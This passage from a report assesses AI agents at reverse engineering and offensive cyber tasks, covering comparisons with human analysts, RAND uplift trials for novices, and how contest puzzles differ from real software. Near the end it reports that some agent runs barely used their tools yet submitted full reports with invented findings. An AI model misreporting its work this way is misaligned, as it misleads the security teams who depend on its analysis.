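The agents also failed puzzles that required more knowledge. In one, the designers had altered a public program so that its instruction codes no longer had their standard meanings. Human solvers could compare the altered program with the original source code, but the agents relied on the standard meanings.

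### Agents and skilled analysts

An agent may solve a puzzle without understanding the program as well as a good analyst would. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Humans vs. Machines*, testing nine models on two small binaries that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. They marked each written explanation out of seven. The human standard for each binary was the ten people with the highest marks relative to the time they took.

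| | Custom network protocol | Encrypted file manager |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The statistical test ruled out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were each more than one point worse than the top people. These models took about 11 minutes per binary, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on the protocol and 47 on the file manager. The researchers had chosen those people partly for their speed, so a typical analyst would probably take even longer. However, two binaries are a very small sample, and neither the models nor the people could run the programs.

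Human analysts kept returning to functions they had already read, but the strongest agents read code from all over the binary and rarely reread it. That works as long as the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real-world binaries against a window of a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The full decompiled code was too long for 1.9% to 39.1% of binaries, depending on the group. Assembly language needs roughly twice the space.

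This limit may already be easing. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that keeps notes from one context window to the next and lets the model search earlier windows.

### How much skill the user needs

RAND, an American research institute, ran a randomised trial from September 2025 to January 2026 to test how much AI helps people who are not experts in attacking computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Its 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, and half had access to AI models. The challenges involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. They differ from FLARE-On puzzles but also require specialist knowledge.

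AI made little measurable difference. Participants had to complete three attacks, each with several linked steps, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but the effects were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request.

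The participants had eight hours and used chatbots from August 2025. Some of the same researchers later gave the challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

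Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is a reasonable inference, but the retest did not include novices. It also changed two things at once, using newer models and replacing chatbots with agents. An agent runs its own commands, whereas a novice with a chatbot has to carry out each instruction and then explain what went wrong. In one case, a model also benefited from progress that another model had left on the target system.

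This suggests that the skills essential to Merket's result were practical, such as setting up Codex and noticing when it was stuck. The SRE-Bench results are better evidence on this point because those agents did actual reverse engineering without human help.

### Contest puzzles and real software

Merket's nine solves may seem hard to square with tests in which agents fail, since a player has to get through every puzzle in turn. A rough calculation shows how high the success rate on each puzzle must be. It treats the puzzles as independent and as hard as the test in question:

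| Success rate per puzzle | Where the rate comes from | Chance of solving nine in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Codex on 2025 contest puzzles, up to three attempts | 0.8% |
| 88.0% | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, one attempt | 32% |
| 99.2% | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 93% |

The Codex of December 2025 would have been very unlikely to complete such a contest alone. GPT-6 Astra would probably have done so, if it ran without its safeguards and had a website to confirm each answer. Merket may have used something in between and helped it, and FLARE-On's puzzles could be easier or harder than those in either test.

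Contest puzzles are probably easier than real software, because a puzzle's designer wants somebody to solve it and so leaves a route to the answer. Companies and malware writers have no reason to leave one. The programs in SRE-Bench are like contest puzzles in this respect, since the team wrote a complete solution for each.

Puzzles are also usually smaller. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 programs that David and Gervais wrote for their benchmark, which were 17 to 54 lines long, with five minutes for each. The same model fully solved 3.8% of SRE-Bench. FLARE-On puzzles can be far bigger than a few dozen lines. A 2025 puzzle had 10,000 libraries, although one method dealt with all of them. The largest commercial programs can have millions of lines, far more than the programs in SRE-Bench.

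Finally, much real analysis lacks the single right answer and quick check that a puzzle has. In the study by Doria and colleagues, 17 runs scored zero, and in about 12 of them the agent barely used its tools but still submitted a full report with invented findings. All of these came from models that anyone can download, not from the leading commercial ones. A contest website would have rejected such an answer at once, but a security team might act on it.

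Agents can do better when the goal is stated clearly. When Spence and colleagues added one sentence explaining how they graded the malware clean-up, Claude Opus 5.5's full-solve rate across the whole benchmark rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. FLARE-On players always know what to look for, while analysts examining unfamiliar malware often have to work out which questions to ask.
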